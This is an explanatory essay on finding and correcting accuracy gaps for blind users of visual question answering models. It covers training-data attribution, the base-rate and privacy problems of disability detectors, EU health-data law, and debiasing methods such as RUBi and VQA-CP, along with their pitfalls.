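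A variant of the method needs no group labels. It separates out validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training data, so it can also find error slices. It raised accuracy to 76.0% for the group of faces on which the model did worst.

Yang and colleagues gave less weight to the examples they had identified with their scores, then retrained classifiers on seven tables of personal data, such as credit and court records. Their measures of unfairness between groups fell by about half on average. The gains were uneven, and the better of their two variants improved fairness by more than half in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and measure.

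Correcting an example can be better than removing it. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) analyses the effect of correcting wrong labels. Corrections in the disadvantaged group narrow the gap between groups, but corrections in the advantaged group widen it, because the model improves for people it already served well. Errors are still worth correcting, but a general clean-up of the data may widen the gap if most of the corrections are in the advantaged group.

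A multimodal model that writes free-form answers is much harder to test than these classifiers, which choose from a few fixed labels. Jain and colleagues followed the original TRAK set-up and trained 100 models, each on half the data, which no developer would do with a large multimodal model. A more realistic plan is to limit attribution to the fine-tuning data and retrain only that stage. If the gap remains, the earlier training data may be the cause.

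### When the necessary examples are missing

Attribution scores only the examples in the training set, so it cannot identify missing ones. If no caption names a Braille note-taker, the method will still produce a ranked list for the model's wrong answer, perhaps with keyboards and calculators at the top. These examples did influence the answer, and removing them might change it from "keyboard" to "calculator", but that would not teach the model to recognize the device. Similarly, in the tiny case, removing answers from 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 can never raise the fitted number above 1.

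Three signs together suggest that training data for an object or task is missing: none of the highest-ranked examples shows it, influence is spread thinly over many examples, and removing the top examples narrows the gap no more than removing random ones. Thinly spread influence is weak evidence by itself, since Grosse and colleagues found it to be normal in large language models. The auditor should also search the captions for the missing terms.

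Influence functions can help choose new data, because the same formula covers adding an example, with ε = +1/N. Adding a sixth answer of 2 raises the fit from 0.8 to 1.0, and the formula gives 1.04. An auditor could collect candidate photographs from blind users, pair them with correct answers, calculate each example's gradient, and estimate which examples would most reduce the group's errors.

The estimate is least reliable when the training data has the largest gaps. The formula assumes small changes to the model's parameters, but a model that has never learned Braille needs large ones. A candidate example could therefore get a low score even though training on thousands like it would teach the model to read Braille. The Braille experiment by Karamolegkou and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on new examples and testing it again. An auditor who suspects missing data should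 do the same on a small scale and, for comparison, train a second copy of the model on an equal number of new examples of other things.

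## Deciding whether a system should recognise who is asking

New training examples take time to collect, so a developer who wants to close a group gap sooner may consider having the system recognise blind users and handle their questions differently. A source classifier that separates blind askers from sighted ones could do this, but it would also be a disability detector running on people who had never mentioned their sight. Das and colleagues showed that algorithms can make this separation and discussed its potential benefits and risks. Much of the evidence for weighing them is more recent.

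### What recognition could improve

Some answers rely on the user being able to see. "It's the one with the red cap" does not help a blind person choose between two bottles. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. One blind participant has a smart speaker that explains the television visually every time. A system that recognised a user as blind could describe shapes and positions instead.

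The system could also be more cautious with blind users, who often cannot check an answer themselves, as the diary study of GPT-4o showed. It could decline to guess at a dose in a blurred photo, or pass the question to a person. Human answerers cost money and take time, as Gurari and colleagues point out, so a service would probably keep them for questions where a mistake could do serious harm.

Other benefits do not depend on who is asking. A finger over the lens spoils a sighted person's photograph too, so the system can warn everyone. The wording of "When does this expire?" shows that it is a request to read text, which is enough for the system to send it to a specialised text reader. Blindness is a poor guide to how much detail a user wants, since the blind and low-vision people whom Kim and colleagues consulted disagreed about this. Before building a detector, a developer should write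 down what the system would do differently for the people it flags, and check whether the picture or the question already provides the information needed to do that.

### Most flagged users would be sighted

Suppose 1% of an assistant's users are blind, and a detector is right 95% of the time for blind and sighted users alike. Among 10,000 users, the detector would produce the following results.

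| | Blind | Sighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as blind | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged users are blind, or 16%. In general, let r be the share of users who are blind, s the share of blind users the detector flags, and f the share of sighted users it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged users who are blind = rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

A source test does not reveal this problem because it draws equal numbers of examples from each dataset. With equal numbers of blind and sighted users, 95% of this detector's flags would be right. If only 1% of users are blind, a detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of sighted users for even half of its flags to be right. If 90% of an application's users are blind, more than 99% of the flags would be right, but the developer could design the application for blind people and leave the detector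 out.

Waiting for several questions from the same person helps less than it would if the detector's errors were independent, because the detector may repeat its mistakes. A sighted person with a tremor or a scratched lens may be flagged again and again, and a blind person who takes sharp photographs may never be flagged. With independent errors, acting only after two flags in a row would raise the share of flagged users who are blind from 16% to 78%.

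How much these errors matter depends on what the system does after it raises a flag. The detector raises about five wrong flags for every right one, so responding differently to flags does more good than harm only if it helps a blind user over five times as much as it hurts a sighted one. A short hint to hold the phone further away would probably meet that standard, but more frequent refusals might not.

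### Disclosure without consent

When Taheri and colleagues asked their 12 participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it rather than a diagnosis. One participant asks assistants to leave out unnecessary punctuation, such as asterisks. Giving instructions lets people choose how much to reveal about themselves, and a system that detects who is asking removes that choice.

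Two participants already thought that an assistant had inferred their disability, in one case from material about blindness that the participant had uploaded. Taheri and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,050 stored memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had entries containing health-related information.

Assistants can bring up stored facts when they are irrelevant or attach them to the wrong person. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, and the assistant now adds a reminder about loosening the bottle cap whenever it suggests a glass of water. Another participant does research for clients, and an assistant attributed a client's details to the participant. A detector could similarly mistake a sighted woman for a blind user because she photographs her blind father's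 prescriptions. If the system stored that guess, it might later describe her holiday pictures as if she could not see them.

Users also worry about who else may learn of a disability. One participant had written about their disability in an assistant's standing instructions, and was later quickly rejected for an internship at the company behind an assistant they used. They wondered whether the company had looked at their history. Nothing in the interview shows that it had, but the participant had no way to rule it out. Draft guidance from the W3C, the web standards body, warns that some website operators may try to discriminate against people who use assistive technology. It also warns that such technology can make its users stand out and so become easier to re-identify, and advises designers of web features to limit what websites can learn about this technology.

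### How answers change with the perceived user

Some users might accept detection in return for better answers, but there is evidence that answers can get worse. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, gave 21 language models 234 neutral questions and 2,106 versions of them that mention a disability. For example, a question about how parents can support children's education at home became one about children with vision impairments. Another language model scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Answers to the version that mentioned a disability scored at least 5% lower in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Across all 21 models, the share ranged from 23% to 57%.

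These percentages are hard to interpret because Panda and colleagues counted the falls but not the rises. They also used two automatic measures of tone and social perception, on which 47% to 62% of pairs got worse. If scores varied at random from one answer to the next, almost half of the pairs would get worse. Average scores are better evidence, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were significantly worse on all three measures when the question mentioned a vision impairment. But this does not show that the model treats blind users worse, because the question about children with vision impairments may be harder to answer, and the parent who asks it may be sighted.

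Llama 3.1 8B often suggested the wrong accommodations, such as wheelchair access for people with visual impairments and Braille or screen readers for people with hearing impairments. Several participants in Taheri and colleagues' study had told assistants about a physical disability and still received advice that ignored it. One has spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and cannot stand. The assistant had information about the condition but still warned them not to stand up too quickly.

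Some answers were condescending. In a description of an author, a writing assistant suggested changing "with" multiple sclerosis to "despite having" it. The author, who is proud to be disabled, objected to the implication that the illness was an obstacle to their achievements.

Models also use a mention of disability to guess other things about the asker. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave the *AccessEval* questions to eight open models and told them to choose the asker's gender, income level and other characteristics from pairs of options. The share of neutral questions for which a model made a guess ranged from 15% for Phi-4 Mini to 94% for Qwen2.5 72B. Mentioning a disability hardly changed how often most models guessed, but it changed what they guessed. Models generally favoured "male" for neutral questions, yet Llama 3.3 70B chose it only 15.3% of the time when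 the question mentioned sensory and cognitive disorders. Because the prompt required a choice, the experiment shows which stereotypes the models have, but not how often these affect ordinary answers.

Two other studies suggest that models form such impressions without being asked. In an example from *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), the model Gemma 2 9B infers that a man discussing clothing design is a woman. For several groups, stereotyped cues still affected the model's impression of the user even when the user had stated a different identity at the start of the conversation. A blind user who corrects a wrong impression therefore cannot be sure that the correction will last.

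In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. They found an internal signal that tracked the change in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Removing the signal often suppressed a cue's influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics, and largely preserved performance on general benchmarks. But how well they could remove one characteristic's influence without disturbing others depended heavily on the model and the characteristic. A developer could not assume that the method would remove a model's assumptions about blindness without also changing how it responds to a user's language or culture.

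All four of these studies concern text. For visual questions, an auditor could send the same photograph and question with no addition, with "I am blind", with "I use a screen reader", and with an irrelevant remark such as "I am left-handed". The irrelevant remark would show how much any extra sentence changes the answer. The auditor would then compare accuracy, refusals, length and unrequested advice across the versions. The auditor should not treat every difference as a harm, because a useful adjustment, such as replacing "the red one" with "the taller one", would count in favour of recognition.

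### What users say about detection

WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, has twice surveyed users of screen readers, which turn what is on a screen into speech or Braille, about a related kind of detection. It asked how comfortable they would be with "allowing web sites to detect whether you are using a screen reader", with and without the condition that this made the experience more accessible. *Screen Reader User Survey #5 Results* reports the answers from January 2014, and *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results* reports those from August and September 2019.

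| Survey | Respondents | Very or somewhat comfortable | The same, if it improved accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,465 | 78.4% | 86.5% |
| 2019 | 1,224 | 62.5% | 72.9% |

Most respondents were comfortable with detection in both 2014 and 2019, but fewer were in 2019, and the share who were "very comfortable" fell from 54.0% to 39.2%. Part of the fall may come from a change in the question, because in 2019 WebAIM added "(and thus web site owners)" after "web sites", which reminds people that someone receives the information. The 2019 survey also had more respondents without disabilities, who are less comfortable with detection, but this explains only about 2 points of the 15-point fall. That estimate applies the 2014 "very comfortable" rates, 55.4% for disabled respondents and 31.4% for the others, to the 2019 mix.

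WebAIM warns that its samples were not controlled and may not represent all screen-reader users. Some experienced users also disagreed strongly with the majority. In *Why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing*, Zehe, writing as both a screen-reader user and a representative of a browser maker, called the 2014 results "rather shocking" and said they should have been the other way around.

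The surveys do not show that people would accept a disability detector in a multimodal model. Their questions were about detecting a screen reader, which is software the user has turned on, whereas a classifier estimates how well a person sees from their photographs and phrasing. The word "allowing" in the questions also implies that the user has a choice. WebAIM's 2026 survey, *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, omitted the earlier questions about detection, although 60.1% of its 1,780 respondents said they commonly used AI to generate image descriptions.

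Whether people prefer an AI reader to a human seems to depend heavily on who receives the data. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,070 US AI users with disabilities and 665 without. According to Taheri and colleagues, 60% of the survey's respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

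The interviews support the same conclusion. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, because it did not judge them. Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking about the company that stores the conversation. One of the three said they could be careful because they had a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service. Someone without such help may share the data despite objecting to the terms.

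### Inferred health data in European law

Article 9(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, prohibits processing "data concerning health" and several other kinds of sensitive data. Article 9(2) lists the exceptions, including explicit consent. Recital 35, part of the Regulation's explanatory introduction, names disability as an example of health information.

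The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the applicant had been penalised for failing to file a declaration of interests. Such declarations appeared online and included information about the person's spouse or partner. The court reasoned that readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the court held that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". A later case concerned Lindenapotheke, an online pharmacy. Brooks, in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data?*, reports that data which can indirectly reveal someone's health count as health data even if the organisation did not intend to process any.

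Wyrick Robbins' *Special Category Edition* noted that the 2022 ruling left open whether an organisation should assume that such deductions are accurate. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In the example above, a "probably blind" label would therefore very likely be health data for all 590 flagged users, including the 495 who can see.

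A developer who wanted to run the detector in the EU would need one of the exceptions, most obviously explicit consent. Asking for consent removes much of the reason for having a detector, because a system that must ask permission to guess whether someone is blind could instead ask what kind of help they want and get a more reliable answer.

Some legal questions remain even without the detector. A year of photographs with a white cane at the edge of the frame might be "liable indirectly to reveal" that the owner is blind. Wyrick Robbins also asked when the link between ordinary data and a sensitive fact becomes too weak to count, and the answer would affect how long a company can safely keep such pictures.

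### Alternatives to guessing

**Asking the user.** Taheri and colleagues recommend that assistants not ask about disability, because no participant wanted a profiling question. The evidence for this is thin. No participant suggested such a question and one was uncomfortable with the idea, but another said they would have answered it. An assistant can avoid the issue by asking about the task, for example, "Shall I read the whole label or just the date?" The answer gives the system the information it needs, and the question can also help a sighted person who has lost their glasses.

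Someone who gives the same instruction every day would be better off saving it once, in a setting they control. Seven of the 12 participants welcomed an assistant that remembered information about their disability or body, because it saved them from repeating themselves. The setting could describe needs, such as "read all text in full" or "don't rely on colour", so that the user need not name a condition. It should also be easy to find; one participant complained that current memory controls are "quite buried". Controls on every message seem less promising. Four of the eight participants who discussed them rejected them, one because nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant.

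An application could offer these settings when it detects a running screen reader, but it should not draw conclusions about the person's sight. In WebAIM's 2019 survey, 12.4% of respondents used a screen reader for reasons other than a disability, and nearly 25% relied at least partly on what they could see. *Am I Vision Impaired?*, a blog post from 2014, says that applications can already learn about assistive technology without permission, and describes a proposed web standard that would have asked the user first.

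A phone can check for blur or a covered lens on the device before it sends a picture, and prompt the user to try again, so the company learns nothing from the check. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants wanted all processing to happen on the device. This privacy is lost if the phone detects a blind user and then sends the company's server a request to "describe this for a blind person", because the request discloses the result. To avoid that, the phone would have to act on the result itself, and a small model on a phone may read labels less accurately than a large one on a server. On-device detection also doesn't change the base rate, so most of the people it flags in a general application would still be sighted.

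**Improving answers for everyone** needs no information about the user, and it helps the blind people a detector would miss. One blind participant said they had much less need to explain their blindness when asking which jar held the garlic salt, because the assistants had improved. People may also prefer this option to separate treatment. In WebAIM's 2019 survey, 45.4% of respondents said they seldom or never used text-only or screen-reader versions of websites, up from 29.3% in 2014.

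However, general improvements can conflict. A prompt in *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025) instructs a model to cover nine categories of disability where relevant. That could improve a guide to planning a public event, but if the model did the same when a blind user asked what flavour a tin of soup was, the user might have to listen to advice for eight other groups before getting an answer. Warnings about unclear photographs can also become a nuisance, since the closed models He and Chen tested rejected almost a third of answerable questions when asked to check them first.

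A sensible default is to improve the answers for everyone, check the photograph for problems, and offer settings for needs that differ. The developer still has to find out whether blind users benefit, but the system will not have recorded who they are. The developer can test this with volunteers who agree to state that they are blind and to have their questions used. Their statements would also be far more reliable than a detector whose flags are wrong five times out of six.

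## Correcting the data or the model, and testing again

A performance gap between groups can have several causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another. For example, a model that has never trained on Braille needs examples of it, which a training method that discourages guessing cannot supply. The table matches four common causes with a first remedy to try.

| Cause | Evidence for it | First remedy |
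|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Captions or questions rarely mention the object or task, and a small trial with new examples narrows the gap | Collect examples from the people who need them |
| Skewed answers | One answer dominates a type of question in the training data | Add images that give the same question a different answer |
| Learned shortcut | The model keeps its answer when the relevant part of the image changes | Balance the data or change the training method |
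| Unsuitable answer style | The facts are right, but the user cannot easily use them | Change the example answers, the instructions or the settings |

Some remedies are narrower, such as giving CLIP a few pictures of each object, which helped when it lacked the objects' names. When particular training examples do harm, tracing and removing them also helps.

### Pairing each question with two images

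VQA v2 is the best-known attempt to correct skewed answers. It pairs a question with two similar images that are meant to have different answers. If one image shows a red fire hydrant and the other a yellow one, a model that reads only "What color is the hydrant?" must get one of them wrong. Goyal and colleagues measured how evenly the answers to each type of question were spread, using entropy, which is higher when no answer dominates. Entropy rose by 56% on average, but for about 9% of the questions the most common answer was the same for both images.

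They then trained models of the time on the original data, on a balanced set of similar size, and on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large. The table shows accuracy on balanced test questions.

| Model | Original data | Balanced data, similar size | All balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Basic model with images | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Best model with images | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

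The best model had scored 60.4% on the original test questions, so it lost about 6 points on the balanced ones and regained 5 after retraining. Only 1.9 of those 5 points came from the balancing, and the other 3.1 came from having twice as much data.

The question-only model and the basic model have similar designs, so the difference between their scores shows how much the images help. This difference grew from 6.2 points with the original data to 7.8 with balanced data of similar size and 8.6 with all the balanced data. The balanced data therefore made the model use the image somewhat more.

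The benefit also depended on the type of answer. With the amount of data held about constant, balancing raised the best model's accuracy by 4.5 points on yes/no questions and 3.1 points on questions about numbers, but lowered it by 0.5 points on all other questions. These include questions about brands and flavours, which blind users often ask.

Pairs also allow a stricter test, which counts how often a model answers the question correctly for both images. One model did so for 13.5% of pairs after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on the balanced data. The share of pairs for which it gave the same answer for both images fell from 59.9% to 49.4%.

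A developer could use the same method for food labels by pairing "Does this contain nuts?" with two similar packets, one of which lists nuts. But pairing only adds images to existing questions, so it will not add questions about cooking instructions if the training set has none.

### Collecting questions from the people who need answers

The most direct source of missing questions is the users concerned, but not every question they ask will be usable. In VizWiz, for example, only 43% of the questions that the application gathered ended up in the public dataset. At that rate, a developer who wants 10,000 usable questions would need to gather about 23,000. Collecting ten reference answers for each usable question, as VizWiz did, would take 100,000 annotations.

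Consent is harder to obtain properly when people cannot see what they are sharing. A photograph of a soup tin may also show a bank letter or a neighbour's face. Someone should describe each picture to the participant before asking to keep it, and the participant should be able to refuse one picture without leaving the study. The neighbour has not consented, so the developer should remove or blur the face.

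Participants should also know that they can withdraw a photograph before training, but that removing its effect from a trained model is much harder.

Privacy filters like the one for VizWiz remove photos of letters and prescriptions. To fill this gap, a developer can ask participants to photograph made-up letters and medicine packets with invented names. The pictures would have realistic blur and framing without revealing anyone's health or finances. Some participants should contribute only to the test set.

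### Weakening a shortcut during training

New data is expensive, so researchers have also tried to change how a model learns from skewed data. Two well-known methods add a small network during training that receives only the question. If this network answers a question correctly, the main model could also answer it without the image.

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, set the two networks against each other.

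1. The main model's question encoder turns the question into a list of numbers.
2. The question-only network receives this list and learns to answer as accurately as it can.
3. The main model learns to answer from the question and the image together.
4. At the same time, training adjusts the question encoder so that the question-only network does worse.

The main model therefore minimises

loss of the main model − λ × loss of the question-only network

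where λ sets the strength of the correction. If λ is too high, the encoder loses even the information that a "What color" question needs a colour as its answer. To limit this damage, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term, which rewards a large difference between the question-only network's uncertainty and the main model's. A model may reasonably expect the sky to be blue, as long as a picture of a grey sky changes its answer.

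RUBi, which Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, introduced a year later, changes how much the model learns from each example.

1. The question-only network gives every possible answer a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The program multiplies the main model's score for each answer by that weight.
3. It calculates the loss from the weighted scores and adjusts the main model accordingly.
4. After training, the developer removes the question-only network.

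The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Suppose most bananas in the training data are yellow. For a picture of a yellow banana, the weights raise the probability of "yellow" from 80% to 94%, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the model learns little from the example. For a green banana, the weights lower the probability of "green" from 50% to 30%, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 and the model learns more from the example.

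### VQA-CP, a test with different answer frequencies

Neither method should improve the score on a test with the same skew as the training data, because guessing the common answer works there. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, had therefore divided the questions of VQA v1 and VQA v2 into new training and test sets, called VQA-CP for "changing priors". They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the VQA v1 version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

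Existing models did badly on VQA-CP. The best one tested scored 59.7% on VQA v2 but only 36.3% on the VQA-CP version of the same data. A question-only model fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

The next table shows what the two training methods gained on VQA-CP v2. UpDn is a 2018 model that detects the objects in a picture and then focuses on those relevant to the question.

| Model and training | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
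|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 39.7% | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% |
| UpDn, adversarial regularisation | 41.2% | 65.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% |
| Cadene and colleagues' model, ordinary training | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12.8% | 43.2% |
| Cadene and colleagues' model, RUBi | 47.1% | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% |

Adversarial regularisation helped an older model, SAN, much more, raising its score from 25.0% to 33.3%. But almost all the gains in the table come from yes/no and number questions. On the other questions, RUBi made no difference and adversarial regularisation lowered UpDn's score by more than 10 points. Both methods also slightly lowered accuracy when the researchers retrained the models on the ordinary VQA v2 data, by 0.7 points for UpDn with adversarial regularisation and 1.9 for RUBi.

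### How a model can score well by reversing its guesses

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a model can score high on VQA-CP without using the image. In VQA-CP, answers that are common in training for a given question opening tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. They wrote a program that uses only the opening words and picks answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their frequency in training. If 80% of the training answers for an opening are "yes" and 20% are "no", the program answers "no" 80% of the time.

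This program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, beating every published method in the comparison. It scored almost zero on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for this trick to work.

Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, so many researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours any setting that reverses the answers. They also checked for side effects by retraining on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so there is little to reverse.

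Teney and colleagues measured the side effects with a simple method of their own, which pairs questions with random images and teaches the model to give the original answer a low score. With the setting that worked best on VQA-CP, the method raised UpDn's test score from 38.8% to 55.4%. But accuracy fell by 10.5 points on held-out questions with the same skew as the training data. When they retrained the model on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be only 2.7 points.

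The results are still consistent with a small real improvement. A milder setting scored 2.0 points higher on the "other" questions in the VQA-CP test, where reversing guesses hardly helps, but 2.3 points lower on held-out questions of the same type.

Weakening the link between questions and answers can also remove useful knowledge. In an example from *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019), a model trained this way answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal, and it struggled with a question that depended on knowing that mustard is yellow.

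### Tests without a reversal

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) tested models on rare answers without reversing the frequencies. It divided GQA questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of a particular flower, and separated the common answers in each group from the rare ones. With ordinary training, UpDn scored 49.1% on common answers and 42.1% on rare ones. With RUBi, it scored 40.8% and 35.7%. The gap shrank from 7.0 to 5.1 points because accuracy fell on both, but more on common answers. Two related methods lowered accuracy even further.

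They also tested a model that received a correct list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture itself. It did almost as well on rare answers as on common ones. This suggests that many errors on rare answers come from failing to recognise what is in the picture, and that better image data or a better image encoder could correct them.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that combine words with objects. For example, when a question in VQA v2 contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, "tennis" is the right answer in 98% of training cases. The rule fails if someone asks about the sports field in the background. About 90% of the rules they found combined words and objects, and a question-only network cannot detect those.

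They collected 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gave the wrong answer. UpDn scored 63.5% on the full validation set and 33.9% on these counterexamples. Of seven methods for reducing bias, none gained more than half a point on the counterexamples, and RUBi lost 1.7 points. The random-image method, which had gained almost 16 points on VQA-CP, did best. The negative result for RUBi is especially credible because three of the four researchers had helped develop RUBi.

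ViLBERT, a model first trained on captioned web images, scored 39.2% on the counterexamples, over 5 points more than UpDn. None of the seven bias-reduction methods improved on UpDn by nearly as much. ViLBERT also had a different design, so training data may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether large models still use these methods

RUBi and adversarial regularisation still seem to be methods for small models. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still uses VQA-CP v2 and reports 71.3%, but with LXMERT, a model from 2019. *QIRL* (2025) says that large models also inherit language bias from their training data, but its method is for conventional models, partly because large ones are difficult to deploy. Developers of leading models disclose little about their training, so some may use related techniques without reporting it.

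The design of current models is probably one reason. Both methods were designed for models with a separate question encoder and a fixed list of possible answers. A current multimodal model usually processes the question and the image together in one large network and writes its answer word by word. Such a model has no separate representation of the question from which to remove clues, and no short list of answers to weight.

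*OAD-Promoter* (2025) gives a large language model more detailed descriptions of the objects in a picture. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

Some methods need no retraining. Visual contrastive decoding, for example, compares the model's score for each word given the original image with its score given a distorted copy, and penalises words that remain likely with the distorted copy. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) compares four training-free methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. The methods raised its score on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, from 87.3 to between 87.6 and 88.3.

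On a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.2% to between 30.6% and 33.1%. But the share of present objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 67.1% to between 58.5% and 65.3%. A blind user who wants to know what is on a table may find missing objects as unhelpful as invented ones. Researchers are still studying the problem, and the benchmark *VTK-Bench* (2026) tests for language priors, meaning a model's tendency to answer from the wording alone.

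### Adapting a model to new users without answers

A developer may have thousands of photographs from blind users but no reference answers for them. Zhang and colleagues, who compared nine visual question datasets, also tested whether a model can adapt to a new dataset without such answers. Their method uses a source classifier in reverse.

1. Train a source classifier to tell the images of the old and new datasets apart.
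2. Adjust the image encoder so that the classifier fails, while keeping its output for the old images close to what it was.
3. Train the question-answering part of the model on the old dataset, using the adjusted encoder.
4. Run the complete model on the new dataset.

The first tests of adaptation used images with artificially altered visual styles. On VQA v2 images in a new style, one model scored 41.0% without adaptation and 42.8% with it, compared with 49.1% after full training on the new style. On the computer-rendered scenes of CLEVR, adaptation raised another model's score from 36.3% to 41.3%. Fine-tuning that model with answers for a tenth of the new data raised its score to 84.2%.

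The gains were marginal between real datasets, which differ in their questions and answers as well as their images. These transfers did not include VizWiz, but adapting to it would probably be difficult too. Making the images look alike to the model cannot teach it an answer that the old dataset never contained. It might also hide blur from the model, although blur is useful evidence that the model should not try to read a date. Collecting answers for even a modest number of the new photographs is likely to help more.

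### Changing the form of the answer

Sometimes a model has the right information but presents it badly. Most reference answers in VQA v2 are a few words long. A model that learns to answer this briefly may reply "pasta" to a blind user who wanted the cooking instructions.

Developers can put a label naming the source dataset before each training question. The model can then associate very short answers with the VQA v2 label instead of giving them to everyone. When the model is in use, developers choose the label for the style they want, or leave it out, without having to guess who is asking.

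A dataset name used as a label, however, is associated with more than answer style. A VizWiz label would also accompany blurred photographs and frequent "unanswerable" replies, so adding it for blind users might make the model decline more questions. Labels that describe the answer, such as "one word" or "read all text", would avoid this. Whichever labels a developer uses, a useful test is to ask the same questions about the same photographs with each label and compare accuracy, refusals and answer length.

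Other questions are ambiguous. If the photograph shows headphones on a table, both "table" and "headphones" are reasonable answers to "What is this?" *BLaVe-CoT* (Cheng and Ruan, 2025) presents a system to detect such cases in questions from blind and low-vision (BLV) users.

1. A multimodal model proposes three answers.
2. A second model marks the part of the picture that each answer refers to.
3. The system measures how much the marked areas overlap and how similar the answers are in meaning.
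4. It decides whether the answers refer to the same part of the picture. If all three are numbers, it relies on the overlap alone.

On a benchmark that combines VizWiz and VQA v2 questions, the system reached an F1 score of 82.6, compared with 80.1 for the best earlier model. On the VizWiz questions, it scored 79.8, compared with 77.2. These scores measure only how well the system identifies questions whose answers share one area. If more than about 70% of the questions were of that kind, a program that labeled every question this way would score higher than 82.6.

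The system also stops once it has decided whether the answers refer to the same area. To help the user, an application would have to act on the result, perhaps by replying, "There are headphones on a table. Which would you like to know about?" Cheng and Ruan did not test whether BLV users find such replies useful.

### Checking whether the correction worked

A correction can raise the average score while widening the gap between groups of users that it was meant to close. In this invented example, a test has 9,000 questions from sighted users and 1,000 from blind users, and a developer tries two corrections.

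| Version | Sighted users | Blind users | Average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 60% | 78.0% | 20 |
| With more web data | 86% | 62% | 83.6% | 24 |
| With blind users' questions | 80% | 70% | 79.0% | 10 |

A developer who looked only at the average would choose the web data. Both groups do better with it, but blind users still get a wrong answer 38% of the time, and the gap grows by 4 points. The gap alone can also mislead, as RUBi's results on rare answers showed, so the developer needs each group's accuracy before and after the correction.

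Even the blind users' 2-point gain from the web data may be due to chance. Because both versions answer the same n questions, the developer can count the b questions that only the new version gets right and the c questions that only the old version gets right. The change in accuracy, with an approximate 95% interval, is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

If the correction fixes 70 of the 1,000 answers and spoils 50, the gain is 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.1.

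A full retest has seven steps.

1. **Test one finished model.** Use the same version, with the same settings, for every check below. Retraining it for a second benchmark can hide side effects, as it did with VQA-CP.
2. **Measure the same group gaps on new data.** Take the questions from people who contributed nothing to the training set, and include the types of question on which the original model failed.
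3. **Repeat the no-image test.** A lower score without images is a good sign only if the score with images holds up, because a model that reverses its guesses will also do worse without images. Add paired images, and a benchmark without the most obvious shortcuts, such as VSI-Bench-Debiased.
4. **Check overall accuracy by type of answer.** Report yes/no, number and other questions separately, so that a gain on easily guessed questions cannot hide a loss on label reading.
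5. **Look for harm to other groups.** Compare accuracy, refusals and omissions for sighted users, users with some vision, and speakers of each supported language. Decide beforehand how large a loss would be unacceptable.
6. **Compare the correction with a control.** Train several copies from different random starting points, and as many again with an equal amount of ordinary new data. If the correction has an adjustable strength, check that its benefit changes with that strength.
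7. **Keep the final test out of development.** Choose settings on a separate validation set. If the developer changes the model after seeing the final results, the next retest needs new questions.
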